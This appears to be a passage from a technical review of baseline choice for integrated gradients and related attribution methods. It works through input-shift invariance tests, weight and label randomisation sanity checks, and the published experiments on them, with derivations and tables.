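Hentschel claims that "why this prediction and not a neutral one?" is the canonical question, and that any baseline other than a neutral one adds information. A refused loan applicant may want a comparison with accepted applicants, and parents may want to compare their daughter's predicted height with that of other girls. Hentschel accepts these questions but calls them contextual. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) makes the same case for the reference data used to compute Shapley values.

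Mamalakis and colleagues explained temperature predictions with three different baselines, and they argue that the right baseline depends on the question being asked. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physical equations, also recommends choosing the baseline case by case and reporting it with the attributions. When a network models flow through rock, for example, zero permeability means that the rock is impermeable, not that the information is missing. The paper compared two baselines, zero and the mean, which scored about equally well on faithfulness, so those scores could not have been used to choose between them.

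Both sides agree that the baseline should depend on the question, but they disagree about whether one question takes priority. Hentschel's argument that one does is only partly convincing, because the neutral prediction itself depends on choices. It is the average outcome under squared error but the median under absolute error. It also depends on who is in the data. A dataset with equal numbers of sick and healthy people would move the disease model's neutral prediction from 2 to 50 per cent. Even with $f_0$ fixed, Hentschel notes that every reference distribution with that average prediction leaves the same total to be attributed. Restricting the distribution to inputs that are individually neutral is a further choice, and it determines how that total is divided among the features.

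CIG is therefore a sensible default for someone with no particular comparison in mind, but it can't replace the threshold baseline for the refused applicant, who already has a specific comparison to make.

Baselines can also be tested on a model whose correct attributions are known. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) does this for baseline values learned by minimising a loss on the features' Shapley values or marginal contributions. On a decision tree built for MNIST, whose structure gives the correct Shapley values, the learned baselines were more accurate than the alternatives. This shows that fitting can help when the correct attributions are agreed on, but the dispute is largely about what those attributions are.

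Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, consider it almost impossible to find an input that produces a desired output. Instead of searching for one, they set the input to all zeros and use the network's resulting output as the output baseline. Their example is DETR, a network that finds objects in images and outputs the coordinates of a box and a score for each class. A black image still produces boxes and scores, and no single input is likely to make all the outputs zero at once.

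The point about several outputs is sound, since a baseline that is neutral for the class score may not be neutral for the box. The claim that neutral baselines are nearly impossible to find is too strong, because FRInGe came fairly close to a uniform prediction on some networks. The greater difficulty is that too many inputs qualify as neutral. Cui and Fan also justify the zeros by saying that people and models both process images through pixel values, for which zero is the natural reference. This does not resolve the problem in Tan's example of a classifier for which black is a class.

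One proposal is to judge explanations by attribution error, the gap between the attributions and the quantity they are meant to explain, instead of by removing pixels. If that quantity is the change in output from baseline to input, the attribution error of IG is the completeness gap, which can be used to check the calculation but not the choice of baseline.

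## Does the explanation survive a shift of the inputs?

One way to test a baseline is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the zero point of a measurement scale, and see whether the explanation changes. Suppose a model computes a fever score of $0.5\,(T-37)$ from a temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius. A patient at 39°C gets a score of 1, and IG with a zero baseline gives the temperature an attribution of 19.5. If the hospital switches to kelvin and adjusts the model so that every patient keeps the same score, the attribution rises to about 156, because the zero baseline is now absolute zero. With a healthy 37°C as the baseline, the attribution is 1 on both scales, provided the hospital converts the baseline too.

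In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues turned this idea into a test of input invariance. They shifted all the inputs by a constant, adjusted the network to cancel the shift, and compared the attributions before and after.

### Two networks with the same predictions

Let $F_1$ be a trained network and $m$ a fixed vector with one value per pixel. The test adds $m$ to every image. A neuron in the first layer used to compute $w\cdot x+b$, and its bias now changes from $b$ to $b-w\cdot m$. For a shifted image, the neuron computes

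$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b ,$$

the same number as before. The weights and all the later layers stay as they were, and nobody retrains anything. The new network $F_2$ therefore satisfies $F_2(x+m)=F_1(x)$, and its gradient at $x+m$ equals the gradient of $F_1$ at $x$.

The implementation-invariance axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues doesn't apply here, because $F_1$ and $F_2$ generally produce different outputs when given the same numbers. IG satisfies the axiom but can still fail this test.

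The cancellation also requires each neuron to have its own bias, as in a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, all positions share one bias per filter. That bias can cancel a uniform shift, except at zero-padded edges, but it generally can't cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

### Three shifts on MNIST

Kindermans and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons for ten epochs on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This network and its counterpart for shifted inputs both classify 98.3 per cent of digits correctly.

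Kindermans and colleagues first subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became $-1$ and white became 0. This changed the heat maps of IG with a zero baseline, because the difference factor is zero wherever a pixel equals the baseline. In the original encoding zero is black, so only the white strokes of a digit can receive attribution, but after the shift zero is white, so only pixels that aren't fully white can. IG with a black baseline gave identical maps for the two networks, because they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset and recomputed it after the shift.

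The second shift added a checkerboard to every image. The black baseline also failed this time, and the checkerboard showed up in the heat maps. This baseline sets every pixel to the lowest value in the dataset, so it was still a uniform image, and the difference between it and the shifted images contained the checkerboard.

For the third shift, they worked backwards from a heat map they wanted to see, a hand-drawn cat. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a chosen map $\hat s$ for a chosen digit $\hat x$ if

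$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial F_1(\hat x)/\partial x}-\hat x ,$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. They limited the shift to between $-0.3$ and $0.3$ to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from IG with either baseline, even though they had designed the shift against gradient times input. A person would notice a cat in an explanation of a digit. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about text and audio models, where nobody could recognise such a manipulation by looking.

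PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the covariance between inputs and outputs, gave unchanged maps under all three shifts. Plain gradients also passed the uniform shift, because they depend on the input only through the activations, which the shift leaves unchanged. SmoothGrad passed whenever the method it averaged did, and failed otherwise.

These results come from comparing, by eye, heat maps from one small network. Those limits matter less than usual because the IG results follow exactly from the formula and would hold for a network of any size.

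### The baseline has to move with the data

Suppose the user explains the shifted image $x+m$ with some baseline $b_2$. The points on the line between them are $b_2+\alpha(x+m-b_2)$. Since $F_2$ takes the shift off again, these correspond to the points

$$(b_2-m)+\alpha\big(x-(b_2-m)\big)$$

for the original network. This is the straight line to $x$ from the baseline $b_2-m$. The difference factor also matches, because $x_i+m_i-b_{2,i}=x_i-(b_{2,i}-m_i)$. So

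$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x+m,\;b_2,\;F_2)=\mathrm{IG}_i(x,\;b_2-m,\;F_1).$$

In other words, shifting the data is the same as leaving the data alone and moving the baseline by $-m$. If $b(X)$ is the baseline that a rule produces from the data $X$, the attributions stay the same when

$$b(X+m)=b(X)+m .$$

A rule with one baseline per input is invariant for all networks only if the baseline moves by exactly $m$ when the input does. In a model that adds up its features, for example, the attribution of feature $i$ is $x_i-b_i$, which changes if the input moves and the baseline doesn't. For a particular network, invariance may hold without this condition, because two different baselines may happen to give the same attributions.

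With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the two-pixel model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-x_2)$ attributions of $(1,0)$ at the input $(1,0)$. Subtracting 1 from both pixels turns the input into $(0,-1)$, and the adjusted model becomes $F_2(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+1)(-x_2)$, which still outputs 1. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(0,-1)$, the first pixel doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. The second changes by $-1$ with a gradient of $-1$, so its attribution is 1. The shift has changed the attributions to $(0,1)$, although the picture, the prediction and the weights are the same.

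The last column of the table uses a shift that adds 1 to the second pixel only.

| Baseline | Original | Both pixels −1 | Second pixel +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Lowest value in the dataset | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Lowest value of each pixel | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mean colour | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.375) | (0, 0) |
| Mean picture | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.375) |
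| Expected gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The first two rows behave as Kindermans and colleagues measured on MNIST. The other rows are derivations.

On the checkerboard, a baseline that uses each pixel's lowest value passes, but one that uses the lowest value in the whole dataset fails. On unshifted MNIST, both baselines are the same black image, because every pixel is black in at least some digits. The black baseline's failure on the checkerboard is therefore easy to fix by computing the minimum separately for each pixel.

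The mean colour has the same weakness as the single minimum. After the second shift, the training pictures are $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$, whose four values average 1. The baseline is then $(1,1)$, which equals the shifted input, so every attribution is zero. The mean picture and the median of each pixel don't have this weakness.

EG passes because every training example moves by $m$. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the same holds when a feature is shifted or rescaled, for any distribution of baselines that changes along with the inputs.

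### Blurred, random and fitted baselines

The same condition settles the remaining baselines, though with two complications. Some of them depend on the input or the model as well as the data, and random ones pass only on average, over many draws. All of these verdicts come from the formulas:

| Baseline | Uniform shift | Shift that varies by pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred copy of the input | Passes | Fails |
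| Uniform noise between fixed limits | Fails | Fails |
| Uniform noise between the dataset's lowest and highest values | Passes | Fails |
| Gaussian noise centred on the input | Passes | Passes |
| Neutral input chosen by quantiles | Passes | Passes |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | Passes | Fails |
| Maximum entropy, every pixel free | Passes | Passes |
| Canonical Integrated Gradients | Passes | Passes |

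A blurred baseline is made from the input but doesn't fully follow every shift of it, because blurring a shifted image gives the blurred image plus the blurred shift. Blurring leaves a uniform shift unchanged (except at the edges, if the blur pads them with zeros), but it turns a checkerboard grey. The checkerboard is then in the input but not in the baseline, so it enters the input-minus-baseline factor.

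An output-fitted baseline should shift with the inputs, because the search for it depends on predictions and the shifted network gives each shifted image its old prediction. Izzo and colleagues search among quantiles of each feature, which move by $m$, and the search stops at the same quantile as before. Canonical Integrated Gradients weights training examples by their predictions, which don't change.

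A gradient ascent search has to shift its starting point and pixel limits along with the inputs. If the software always starts from zeros or clips values to between 0 and 1, even the version that varies every pixel can fail.

Tan claims that the maximum-entropy baseline passes the uniform-shift test, and Tan's MNIST experiment partly checks this. The best baselines for two networks only roughly followed the entropy peak, and one of those networks was a shifted version of another in the experiment. Algebraically, the best baselines of the original and shifted networks should have differed by exactly the shift. A likely reason for the mismatch is that Tan used 17 methods to build a substitute for the correct attributions, and one of them, gradient times input, itself fails the test.

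### A gap in the argument for PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues explain PatternAttribution's success by saying that its pattern depends on a covariance, and that adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. This is right for the linear pattern. It doesn't hold for the separate formula that Kindermans and colleagues introduced for neurons followed by a ReLU. Its numerator is $\mathbb E_+[xy]-\mathbb E_+[x]\,\mathbb E[y]$, where $\mathbb E_+$ averages only over inputs that make the neuron fire. Shifting the inputs by $m$ adds

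$$m\,\big(\mathbb E_+[y]-\mathbb E[y]\big),$$

which is zero only if the neuron's average output is the same when it fires as it is overall. For a neuron that sometimes has a negative output, it never is.

The earlier neuron has weights $(1,-1)$ and receives $(1+e,\,e)$ or $(e,\,1+e)$ equally often. Its ReLU pattern was $(1,0)$. Subtracting 1 from both inputs changes the pattern to $(0,-1)$, which moves all the credit from the first input to the second. Centring the inputs first would restore invariance, but it would also make the pattern $(0.5,-0.5)$, the same as the linear one.

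The measured result can still be correct. If Kindermans and colleagues kept the patterns they had fitted to the original images, nothing in the backward pass depends on the shift, so the heat maps have to match. They would also match with linear patterns. But if someone refits ReLU patterns to the shifted data, the heat maps may not match.

### Is the test fair to the zero baseline?

Tan objects that the comparison "lacks fairness" because Kindermans and colleagues recomputed the black baseline after the shift but kept the zero baseline fixed. When Tan reproduced the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5 and moved the zero baseline along with the data, that baseline also gave unchanged heat maps.

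The objection has older support in economics, where researchers use the same mathematics to divide costs. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, list an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires that neither the units nor the zero point of a variable affect its attribution. They apply the change of scale to the starting values as well as the final ones, which for IG means the baseline as well as the input. The method they study, known as Aumann–Shapley, is IG under another name, and it satisfies the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, carry the axiom over to machine learning with the example of a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. (The original IG paper printed it with the model transformed in the wrong direction, as Lundstrom and colleagues noticed.)

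So the rule "always use zeros" fails the test, while the IG formula itself passes. The test is still useful because many people follow this rule, which is also Captum's default. If one engineer scales pixels to between 0 and 1 and another to between $-1$ and 1, the first compares each image with black and the second with mid-grey, though neither deliberately chose a baseline.

Tan also reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the heat map even though the zero baseline received the same shift, and concludes that every baseline fails under non-uniform shifts. The heat map can't change if the biases fully cancel the shift, because the equation above holds for any $m$. Tan's explanation relies on a plot of the network's entropy for inputs whose pixels all have the same value. After the shift, these inputs correspond to original images with a cross subtracted. The curve looks different because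 it runs through a different set of images, not because the network has lost its old behaviour. The changed heat map more likely comes from incomplete cancellation, which a convolutional layer with shared biases would produce.

### Normalising first

Kindermans and colleagues point out that many of the failing methods would pass if one normalised the data in a way that undoes the shift. Subtracting the training mean from each pixel does this because the mean also moves by $m$. The network then receives the same numbers as before, so any constant baseline gives the same attributions.

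Normalising the inputs works by turning the constant baseline into a data-driven one, since zero now stands for the mean image. The details of the normalisation therefore matter, as they do for the baselines in the table. Subtracting one average per colour channel, as is common for photographs, removes a uniform shift but not a checkerboard pattern. If the pipeline still subtracts an average computed before the shift, it removes neither.

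### Bad baselines that pass

A baseline that moves with the data can still be useless. Any single training image, whatever it shows, passes the test for every shift when used as the baseline. The input itself also passes, and the resulting attributions satisfy completeness, but they are zero for every feature.

Baselines close to adversarial examples also pass this test. For the microphone readings $(7,5)$, using the nearest neutral input as the baseline wrongly split the credit equally between the two microphones. Shifting the readings and adjusting the bias moves this nearest input by the same amount, so the wrong attributions stay the same.

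The test also can't distinguish between the mean picture, EG and the minimum of each pixel, which all pass even though they gave the dark pixel attributions of 0.375, 0.5 and 0. Failing the test is a good reason to reject a rule for choosing baselines, but passing it is very weak evidence that the attributions are right.

### Changes of scale and other transformations

Kindermans and colleagues define input invariance as the requirement that an explanation be as sensitive as the model to any transformation of the inputs. Their experiments were narrower. They showed that a constant shift is enough to break many methods, but left open which methods or reference points would be reliable for all possible transformations.

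IG attributions stay the same under a change of units if the baseline changes in the same way as the inputs, a property called affine scale invariance. If each feature $x_i$ becomes $c_ix_i+m_i$ with $c_i>0$, the gradient is divided by $c_i$ and the difference between input and baseline is multiplied by $c_i$, so their product is unchanged. The property holds when the baseline is the mean, median or minimum of each feature, and it also holds for EG.

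Some methods that pass every shift fail when the inputs are rescaled. The plain gradient of the fever score is 0.5 per degree Celsius but 0.28 per degree Fahrenheit. The nearest neutral input also fails as a baseline, because distance depends on the units. If the second microphone reports its readings on a scale with numbers twice as large, the attributions from that baseline change from $(1,1)$ to $(1.6,0.4)$. A change of scale therefore detects a bad baseline that a shift misses, and it would be easy to add to the test.

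Transformations that mix features are different. Suppose the software stores the first reading and the sum of the two readings, so that $(7,5)$ becomes $(7,12)$. A network can undo this with its first-layer weights, and the microphone model becomes $2u_1-u_2$. The first feature is the same number as before, but its attribution changes for every baseline, even when the baseline goes through the same conversion:

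- all zeros: from 7 to 14
- training mean: from 4 to 8
- signal removed: from 2 to 4

This may not be a fault. Increasing the first reading while holding the second fixed is a different change from increasing it while holding the sum fixed, so the two attributions measure different effects.

IG's sensitivity to a non-linear change in one feature is harder to excuse. Such changes are common, since cameras and image formats often store brightness on a curved scale. In the two-pixel model, with the baseline $(0,1)$ and the input $(1,0)$, IG gives each pixel 0.5. If we instead store the square of the first pixel's brightness and have the model take the square root first, the baseline and the input keep their values, because $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$. But the straight line between them passes through different pictures, and the attributions become $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. The baseline was transformed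 correctly, so the remaining sensitivity comes from IG's path.

Baseline Shapley, the alternative that Sundararajan and Najmi propose, avoids this problem. It runs the model only on combinations in which each feature has either its input value or its baseline value. Any one-to-one recoding of a single feature doesn't change those outputs, so both pixels keep their attribution of 0.5.

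## Does the explanation change when the weights are randomised?

Unlike a shift of the inputs, replacing the trained weights with random numbers should change an explanation. A heat map that looks the same afterwards can't help anyone debug the trained network. IG with a black baseline appeared to fail this check in 2018. Two of the method's inventors replied that the baseline was partly responsible, so it is natural to repeat the test with a baseline taken from data.

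### The two randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe one test that randomises a network's weights and another that randomises the training labels. In the first, the parameter randomisation test, they compute a trained network's attributions for an image, replace the weights with random ones, and compute the attributions again. They mostly randomise the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down, until no trained weights are left. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained.

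The label randomisation test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The second network is trained until it predicts more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels correctly. It can only do that by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Attributions that depend on how images relate to labels should therefore differ between the two networks.

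Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. It can use the signed attributions or their absolute values, which treat a pixel that raises the score by 2 the same as one that lowers it by 2. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, which is closer to what a viewer sees. It is 1 for identical images.

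Adebayo and colleagues ran both tests on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. They also ran the parameter test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, clearly failed because its maps barely changed at any stage. IG's result depended on the measure, and people had been arguing about it for months.

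### Shared zeros and missing signs

The argument began with a workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It reported that networks with random weights give explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. On MNIST, the rank correlation between IG maps before and after randomisation stayed close to 1. Sundararajan and Taly objected to the comparison's use of a black baseline together with absolute values.

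To see why, suppose an image has five pixels with brightness $(0,0,0,0.2,1)$, and two unrelated linear networks have weights $(3,-1,2,-2,1)$ and $(-1,2,1,1,-2)$. With a black baseline, the attributions are $(0,0,0,-0.4,1)$ and $(0,0,0,0.2,-2)$. Their absolute values rank the pixels in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed attributions is $-1$.

The effect of the zeros is easy to calculate for larger images. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels gets zero from both networks, and the remaining attributions are unrelated positive numbers. The zeros tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which gives a rank correlation of

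$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

The correlation is 0.86 when half of the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation and pointed out that nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. Two unrelated networks would therefore produce a correlation close to 1.

With the black pixels left out, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at around 0.4. The remaining similarity comes from the difference factor. Once the gradients are random, each attribution is the pixel's brightness times a random number, and the brightness is the same for both networks. The correlation between two such products averaged 0.424, close to the level found between the trained and randomised networks.

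With the signs kept and all pixels included, the correlation fell to 0. The zeros shared at black pixels inflate the correlation only when the signs are dropped. Otherwise they rank roughly in the middle, between the negative and positive attributions, and add almost nothing to the correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly also redrew the maps with positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. As they randomised the weights, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative, whereas the trained network's attributions covered whole strokes. The sum of the attributions also moved towards zero, as completeness requires when the network stops recognising the digit. An ordinary heat map hides this because the software rescales every map to the same range. They claim only that the experiment hadn't shown IG to be untrustworthy, not that IG is trustworthy, and their measurements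 cover only IG on MNIST.

Small attributions are also a problem outside image classification. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the parameter test to IG on a graph-based Earth-system model, where each prediction depends on a small region and most attributions are almost zero. It uses the Pearson correlation of the values instead of their ranks, because the many near-zeros would inflate the rank correlation. With absolute values, this only partly solves the problem. If 80 per cent of the attributions are zero in both explanations and the rest are the magnitudes of unrelated normal variables, the Pearson correlation is still 0.58. *GNN-VIEW* also compares each explanation with the input, which is a useful control for maps that mostly depict the input.

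### What a viewer sees

In their longer paper, Adebayo and colleagues added the signed comparison and got the same result. IG's signed correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised, on both Inception v3 and the small networks. They kept their criticism but limited it to how the maps look. After several stages of randomisation, the bird is still visible in the IG map, and SSIM and the unsigned rank correlation remain high. In the label test, many attributions changed sign but the digit stayed visible. An analyst could easily mistake the map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

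They trace this to the multiplication by the input. If one multiplies an image, pixel by pixel, by two unrelated random vectors, both products still look like the image. This can't be only because both products are zero at the same pixels, since a photograph usually has few pixels at exactly the baseline value. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the sum of the attributions usually can't be seen in a heat map and so doesn't affect how people perceive one.

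The two sides now agree on the measurements. IG's signed values depend on the weights, but a map of their absolute values mostly shows the input. The criticism therefore matters a great deal to someone who judges a network by unsigned heat maps, but little to someone who works with the signed values.

There is little evidence on whether people are misled. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed 54 people the predictions and heat maps of several dog-breed classifiers, including one with a randomised output layer. Participants firmly rejected that classifier, but mostly because it named the wrong breeds and rarely because of its heat maps, so they might have done worse with the maps alone.

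### What a different baseline can change

A data-driven baseline cannot improve the result of the signed comparison. If a random network's gradients are equally likely to be positive or negative, its signed attributions are uncorrelated with another network's, whatever the difference factor is. The baseline matters for unsigned maps, where it determines how many zeros and how much of the remaining pattern the two networks share.

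With the mean image as the baseline, a black pixel gets an exact zero from both networks only if it is black in every training image. In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are black in all 60,000 training images. By the formula above, shared zeros alone would give a rank correlation of 0.23 instead of 0.98.

EG has somewhat more shared zeros because it uses a limited number of baselines. A pixel that is lit in one training image out of a thousand has an 82 per cent chance of being black in all 200 randomly drawn baselines. If it is also black in the input, its attribution is exactly zero.

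The median picture has far more black pixels. If the training images are 80 per cent black on average, at most 40 per cent of the pixels can be lit in half or more of the images, so at least 60 per cent of the median picture is black. In a digit that is also 80 per cent black, at least 40 per cent of the pixels therefore match the baseline, which is enough for a correlation of 0.77.

Removing the exact zeros still leaves the difference factor, which both networks share. To see how much similarity it causes, write the magnitude of an attribution as $|d_i|\,|r_i|$, where $d_i$ is the difference factor and $r_i$ is the average gradient along the path. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

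$$\ln|\mathrm{IG}_i|=\ln|d_i|+\ln|r_i|.$$

Two random networks have the same $d_i$ but different $r_i$. Let $V_d$ be the variance of $\ln|d_i|$ across the pixels and $V_r$ the variance of $\ln|r_i|$. If the gradients are independent of each other and of $d_i$, the covariance between the two networks' log magnitudes is $V_d$, and each has a variance of $V_d+V_r$. Their correlation is therefore

$$\frac{V_d}{V_d+V_r}.$$

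For normally distributed gradients, $V_r=\pi^2/8\approx1.23$. If the pixels' brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the baseline is black, $V_d=1$ and the correlation is 0.45. This is close to the 0.424 that Sundararajan and Taly measured, although theirs is a rank correlation and the brightness of pen strokes is not evenly spread.

If the baseline is the mean colour, 0.5, instead of black, distances from it run from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1. Dark pixels can now stand out as well as bright ones. But halving every distance lowers all the logarithms by the same amount, so $V_d$ is still 1 and the correlation between the two networks' maps is still 0.45.

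The mean colour helps much more on a sparse image. If 80 per cent of the pixels are black and 20 per cent are white, the mean colour is 0.2, which is 0.2 from the black pixels and 0.8 from the white ones. Then $V_d=0.31$ and the correlation of the log magnitudes is 0.20. The rank correlation is 0.23, compared with 0.98 for the black baseline. A large improvement on MNIST would therefore be weak evidence of a similar improvement on photographs.

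For EG, the result depends on how much the random network's gradients vary from one baseline to another. If they don't vary at all, as in a linear model, EG gives the same attributions as the mean picture. If the gradients for different baselines are unrelated, the typical size of the averaged attribution is proportional to

$$\sqrt{(x_i-\mu_i)^2+\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the pixel's mean and standard deviation in the training data. This effective distance can't shrink to zero for a pixel that varies, so the shared pattern is much weaker. The table gives the correlations for an image with evenly spread brightness, assuming that each pixel is also evenly spread between 0 and 1 in the training data.

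| Baseline | Effective distance from baseline | $V_d$ | Correlation of log magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Mean colour or mean picture | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| EG, same gradient for every baseline | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| EG, unrelated gradients | 0.29 to 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Maximum distance | 0.5 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A real random network should fall somewhere between the two rows for EG. The last row is a baseline from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that replaces each pixel with black or white, whichever is farther from it. It does best in the table, but according to the article it doesn't really represent missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original image. A poor baseline can do well in this test if its difference factor is even, because that lowers the correlation.

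### What researchers have measured

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes both IG with a black baseline and EG with 200 training images as baselines. It also repeats the parameter randomisation test on VGG-16, but Adebayo and colleagues left EG out of that experiment because it took too much computation. Their numbers for EG come from related tests.

In the closest of these, they explained Fashion-MNIST images with a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, then explained the same images with networks trained on other data. The two networks in each comparison differ in all their weights, but neither has random weights. The table gives the SSIM between the two explanations, averaged over 190 images.

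| Second network | IG, black baseline | EG, 200 training images | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MNIST | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Trained on birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The maps look alike with either baseline. The differences between IG and EG are less than two standard errors and don't all go in the same direction. The rank correlations are within 0.003 of zero for both methods. IG's are this low even though the images have mostly black backgrounds, which suggests that Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions.

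There may be an error in the code or the table behind these results, because the EG column matches gradient times input to two decimals in every row. Even the rank correlations, which are essentially noise, are nearly equal, and with the ImageNet network both are $-0.0025$. Two different methods would rarely agree so closely. If the results are correct, averaging over training images doesn't remove the visual similarity.

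Two other experiments in the paper are less informative about the baseline. In the first, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo, then compared its heat maps with a mask that puts all the importance on the background. IG scored 0.70 and EG 0.63, but both scored 0.85 against a second mask, weighted by the attributions for the background alone. In the second, a milder form of the label test, they flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. The maps for a mislabelled image and the same image with its correct label had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

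Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the difference factor rather than changing it in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They randomised an Inception network layer by layer and ran IG with and without the factor, repeating each stage ten times. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half as high as with it. The signed rank correlation was near zero either way. The difference factor therefore causes much of the visual similarity, as the formula suggests, but IG no longer satisfies completeness without it.

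The same paper tested BERT, a language model, on film reviews, and the maps changed after randomisation even with the difference factor. Kokhlikyan and colleagues add up the attributions of a word's hundreds of embedding values to get one number per word. In a random network, positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the typical size of the sum depends on how far the word's whole vector is from the baseline. If those distances vary by around 10 per cent from word to word, $V_d$ is about 0.01 and the correlation is below 0.01. In this test, replacing the baseline would probably matter less for text than for images.

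Kokhlikyan and colleagues also randomised the weights for GradientSHAP, Captum's version of EG, and its maps changed. But they computed those maps without multiplying the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the baselines only affected where the software took the gradients. The test therefore leaves out the factor through which the baseline was thought to cause the failure.

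None of these experiments randomises the weights, keeps the difference factor and changes only the baseline. The idea that EG passes where a black baseline fails therefore rests on the formulas, which for photographs are consistent with anything from a large improvement to none.

The comparison should use the same draws from the training data for both networks, because otherwise sampling noise lowers the correlation even if the weights make no difference. Running EG twice on the trained network with different draws would show how large this effect is. Random networks may also need more steps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that an error score related to completeness rose from about 3 to over 12 million as they randomised Inception. They suspect that the gradients become too irregular for the sum to approximate the integral well, and suggest more steps or smoother activation functions.

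### A reference from the data that fails

Adebayo and colleagues tested PatternAttribution, the covariance-based method that passed all three input shifts, by randomising VGG-16's weights from the top layer down. The method's maps hardly changed as long as the lower layers kept their trained weights. PatternNet and several methods that don't use covariance behaved the same way.

The backward pass causes this, not the data. These methods send the output score back through the layers by multiplying it by a series of matrices whose entries are mostly positive. For example, if a layer maps $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$, three such layers map $(1,0)$ to $(14,13)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(13,14)$. The two vectors start out perpendicular and end up pointing in nearly the same direction. With more layers, the starting vector affects only the overall scale of the map, which a heat map doesn't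 show. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof of this convergence by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf.

Ordinary IG doesn't have this problem because it uses true gradients, whose positive and negative terms can cancel. Ordinary IG with a covariance-based baseline would avoid it too. PGIG, which combines IG's path with PatternAttribution's modified backward pass, may well have the problem, but the experiment didn't include PGIG.

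### When similar maps are correct

The parameter test assumes that a trained network and a random one should have different explanations. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a case where they shouldn't. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise across every MNIST image and set its brightness according to the digit's class. A network trained on these images classified more than 99 per cent of the test set correctly. EG, with training images as baselines, gave almost the same map for this network as for a random one. The trained network could identify the class from the noise all over the image, so a map that looks like scattered noise may be accurate.

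They built the example to produce this result, and note that people normally run the test on unaltered images. But nobody knows what the correct maps for an ImageNet classifier look like, so an unaltered dataset may contain a weaker version of the same coincidence.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turn this into a general objection. In an ordinary MNIST image, the digit is the only object. A trained network should respond to it, and a random network will often respond to it too, because random filters also react to edges. The task affects both the trained network and the images that researchers use for the test, so it is a confounder in the comparison. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks $t$ for which the image $x$ could have served:

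$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S$ is the explanation, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network.

To test the idea, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. Guided backpropagation, which fails the original test, gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. They got similar results with digits next to added shapes, and with pairs of small photographs in which only one determined the label. Plain gradients also passed, so the revised test no longer favours either method. They conclude that the test may be too weak to help people choose between methods.

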